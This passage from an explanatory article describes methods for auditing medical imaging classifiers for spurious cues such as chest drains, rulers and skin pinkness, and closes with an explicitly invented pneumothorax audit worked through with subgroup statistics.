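3. Two dermatologists examined thousands of pairs in random order, without knowing which image the classifier had called malignant. They described the differences in their own words.
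4. The team counted how often each difference appeared and in which direction it went.

Darker pigment in the mole was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. But the classifiers responded to the skin around the mole too, including its hair, texture and pinkness. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of pairs.

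A generator can change several things at once, so DeGrave and colleagues tested pinkness separately by shifting the colour of 20,260 real images. Pinker images made Scanoma, one of the smartphone apps, more likely to predict cancer, but lowered the output of another classifier, DeepDerm, by as much as 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop that large would change a score of 0.6 from malignant to benign. A different lamp or camera setting could have the same effect.

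The team couldn't confirm most of the other features this way, because no reliable tool changes a pigment pattern and nothing else. For example, malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, but the team couldn't tell from the images whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or lighting. The counts also don't measure how much a feature affects the score, since dermatologists may overlook a subtle change that moves the score a lot. Rare cues may never appear in the generated images.

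The method also requires the model's weights, and several developers refused to share theirs. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar framework from Google, in which experts from several disciplines interpret the generated images.

### Grouping thousands of maps

An auditor who looks at twenty maps could easily miss a cue that affects one image in fifty. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups thousands of maps by similarity. In their best-known example, an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner.

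Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain the calculation. For two maps hᵢ and hⱼ, the software computes a similarity

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose each map has only two cells, lung and corner, and 2σ² = 0.5. Maps of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a similarity of 0.08. The software treats these numbers as links between maps and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from them to place closely linked maps near each other. Someone then looks at each group and judges whether its images share a sensible feature or a spurious cue.

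The *Reveal2Revise* procedure starts with such a search and then repairs the model. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, applied it to skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and heart recordings. When they grouped ordinary maps of melanoma images, they found the images with a black circular border, which is always in the same place, but missed the rulers that doctors lay beside a mole, because the rulers' position varies. The rulers did form a group when the team used relevance scores from inside the network, which depend less on position.

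Once the team had some images with a cue, it looked for a direction h in the network's internal activations a(x) that separated them from images without it. Every other image then gets a score:

bias score = h · a(x)

With h = (0.8, 0.6), an image with activations (2, 1) scores 2.2 and one with (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.7, so a person would check the first image sooner. The team used the ranking to find rulers and pacemakers that earlier labelling had missed. They then reduced the model's use of the cue and tested it on images with the cue inserted into every class. All the repair methods improved accuracy on those images.

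A repair can also remove useful features that the network stores in a similar direction, so an auditor should test a repaired model as if it were new. The search looks for unusual groups, so it may miss a cue that dominates a class. Pahde and colleagues had this problem with a timestamp they had inserted themselves.

Delzer and Bender got much less from SpRAy. They used it to label which images contained a known cue, and the labels were good enough to use in only five of nine dataset versions. In one version, a watermark was usually bolder on photographs of smiling people, but ten photographs showed an unsmiling person with a bold watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 photographs to that group, and only six belonged there. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have done the same.

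The test was hard, with 1,000 images per dataset and as few as ten in the rarest groups. One of the failures would still have been useful to an auditor. In a set of tissue images, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, instead of by the planned cue.

### Looking inside the network

An auditor who has the model's weights can also search for the parts of the network that respond to a cue. In a vision transformer, these include attention heads, which set how much information each patch of the image takes from every other patch. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 heads in one such network and found a head that concentrated on text in the top left corner of chest X-rays. In 123 of 200 images, it gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the centre. After the researchers replaced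 the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in those 123 images and stayed about the same in the other 77.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then disabled the head in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. Predictions changed for 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others (p = 0.340). Disabling two more heads also produced no clear difference between the groups. They conclude that the network stores the text in many places and that testing outputs can't detect the problem.

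The results fit a simpler explanation equally well: the diagnoses don't depend on the text. The researchers first found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, which had never had a chance to link hospital text with disease. They erased the text to see where the head's attention went, but don't report whether erasing it changed any diagnosis. An auditor would need that test before treating the head as more than a lead.

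Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, come closer to linking an internal feature to errors. They trained a pneumothorax classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with the disease had a drain and nobody else did. To search for cues, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the classifier's activations with a few features from a large dictionary, here 64 out of 12,288. They kept the 120 features that best separated patients with and without pneumothorax, and asked a language model to rate how likely each was to be spurious. The language model had no drain labels, but the features it rated highest included drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

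The team measured accuracy separately for the four combinations of disease and drain. In the worst group it was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Penalising the classifier for relying on the suspicious features raised its worst-group accuracy to about the level of the balanced classifier, and sometimes above it. These results are much better evidence of reliance on a feature than a description of what the feature responds to.

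The search was easier than a real audit because drains matched the diagnosis perfectly in training and so were bound to rank high among the 120 features. The test set was also small, with only 25 patients per group. If a classifier got 14 of 25 right (56%), the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 37% to 73%.

### New hospitals and groups of patients

External validation requires no theory about what the model uses, so a hospital can act on poor results without knowing their cause. In *Mask of Truth*, models trained on complete images from another collection scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.56 for pneumothorax on 22,004 X-rays from the NIH. All five skin cancer classifiers also performed poorly on Stanford photographs that none of them had trained on.

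However, the results don't identify the cause. Models trained only on images cropped to the outline of the lungs scored no more than 0.60 on the NIH images, even though cropping had removed any markers outside the lungs from their training data. Some of that drop may have come from testing them on complete images. Differences in patients, scanners and labelling can also lower a score.

Subgroup results are more specific. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to find breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose images had different colours. In the training set, 98% of images showed either cancer from one hospital or cancer-free tissue from the other. Accuracy was 99.0% on validation images with the same pattern, 55.3% on a balanced test set and 9.2% for the worst combination of hospital and diagnosis. The validation set contained only two images from each rare combination, too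 few to measure performance on them.

This comparison requires someone to label the cue in every test image, which is practical for a drain but may be impossible for scanner noise. The groups can also differ in other ways. Patients with drains may have larger lung collapses that are easier to see, so the auditor has to compare patients whose disease is equally visible.

### Models built to be interpretable

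Cynthia Rudin would avoid much of this investigation by using interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, it could replace the model. If explanations are right nine times in ten, users don't know which ones are wrong. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially on tabular data with meaningful columns.

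Anyone who reads the toy classifier's formula can see that it uses the tag. In a real imaging model, though, the lesion and tag detectors would be networks, and a readable sum of their outputs wouldn't explain how they work.

Rudin helped develop one answer for images, prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with learned examples and add up the similarities. The network's explanation is that part of the new image looks like part of a training image. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, showed that two patches can be similar inside the network without looking alike to a person. Specially designed noise, and even ordinary JPEG compression, could produce matches that made no sense to a viewer.

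This doesn't defeat Rudin's argument, because the similarities do determine the prediction, so an auditor at least knows which comparisons to question. But the similarities don't show whether the network matched a patch because of a collapsed lung, a drain or the file format. A prototype network therefore needs the same masking and subgroup tests as any other model.

### An invented audit from start to finish

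The hospitals, patients and numbers in this example are invented. A developer reports that its pneumothorax model has a sensitivity of 0.83 at Hospital A, meaning it flags 83% of patients who have the disease. Hospital B is considering buying the model and hires an auditor.

The auditor starts with Grad-CAM maps of 60 correctly flagged X-rays, 30 with a drain and 30 without. In 21 of the 30 with a drain, the hottest cell touches the drain. In the 30 without one, the colour is on the lung and nothing looks wrong. The drain passes through the area where air collects, and each cell is too large to separate the two, so a model that used only the air could have produced the same maps. The maps therefore justify testing whether the model uses the drain, but they don't justify any conclusion about whether it does.

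For the masking test, the auditor takes 200 flagged X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax and a drain, and paints over the drain with matching tissue. This removes the flag from 58 of them. Painting over a strip of the same size elsewhere on the same lung removes it from 8. The auditor also pastes a drain onto 200 X-rays with neither a drain nor a pneumothorax, and the number of flags rises from 12 to 70. The drain clearly affects the output, though the painting may sometimes have hidden a little of the air too. In the 142 images that kept their flag, the model could be using the air, a heart-monitor lead or something else.

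Next comes the subgroup table for Hospital A:

| Patients | Flagged | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 360 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 55 of 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 20 of 50 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.54 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 57 of 950 | 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.08 |

The auditor checks whether the size of the collapse explains the gap between 0.90 and 0.55. A radiologist grades each pneumothorax as small or large:

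| Size | Flagged, with drain | Flagged, no drain |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 132 of 160 (0.83) | 35 of 70 (0.50) |
| Large | 228 of 240 (0.95) | 20 of 30 (0.67) |

If the patients without drains had the same mix of sizes as those with drains, the model's sensitivity for them would be 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.60. Size therefore accounts for about 5 of the 35 percentage points.

The overall sensitivity depends on how many patients with a pneumothorax already have a drain. At Hospital A it is 80%, and at Hospital B about 20%:

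Hospital A: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.83

Hospital B: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.62

For every 100 patients with a pneumothorax, the model would miss 17 at Hospital A and 38 at Hospital B. Most of the missed patients at Hospital B would have no drain. An alert could help these patients most, because a drain usually means a doctor has already found the pneumothorax.

The auditor could write the finding like this:

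> At Hospital A, the model flagged 360 of 400 patients with a pneumothorax and a chest drain (sensitivity 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 0.93) and 55 of 100 with a pneumothorax and no drain (0.55, 0.45 to 0.64). The size of the pneumothorax explained only a small part of the difference. Painting over the drain removed the flag in 58 of 200 X-rays, while painting over a similar area elsewhere on the lung removed it in 8. This indicates that the drain influences the model's output in some patients. About 20% of patients with a pneumothorax at Hospital B have a drain. If the sensitivities from Hospital A hold there, overall sensitivity would be about 0.62, but the auditor has not tested the model on images from Hospital B. These tests do not establish what the model uses when there is no drain or rule out other spurious cues. The auditor used attribution maps only to choose which cue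 to test.

Among patients without drains, the model flagged 55% of those with a pneumothorax and 6% of those without one, so it does pick up something related to the disease. It would therefore be wrong to report that the model detects drains and not pneumothorax. If painting over the drain had made no difference, the auditor would still report the gap in sensitivity but could not say what caused it.

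The projection of 0.62 is also uncertain. It ranges from 0.54 to 0.69 across the confidence interval for patients without drains, with the other figures held fixed. Hospital B can replace the projection with a measurement by running the model on its own past X-rays. It would need about 380 patients with a pneumothorax and no drain to measure the model's sensitivity in that group to within five percentage points.
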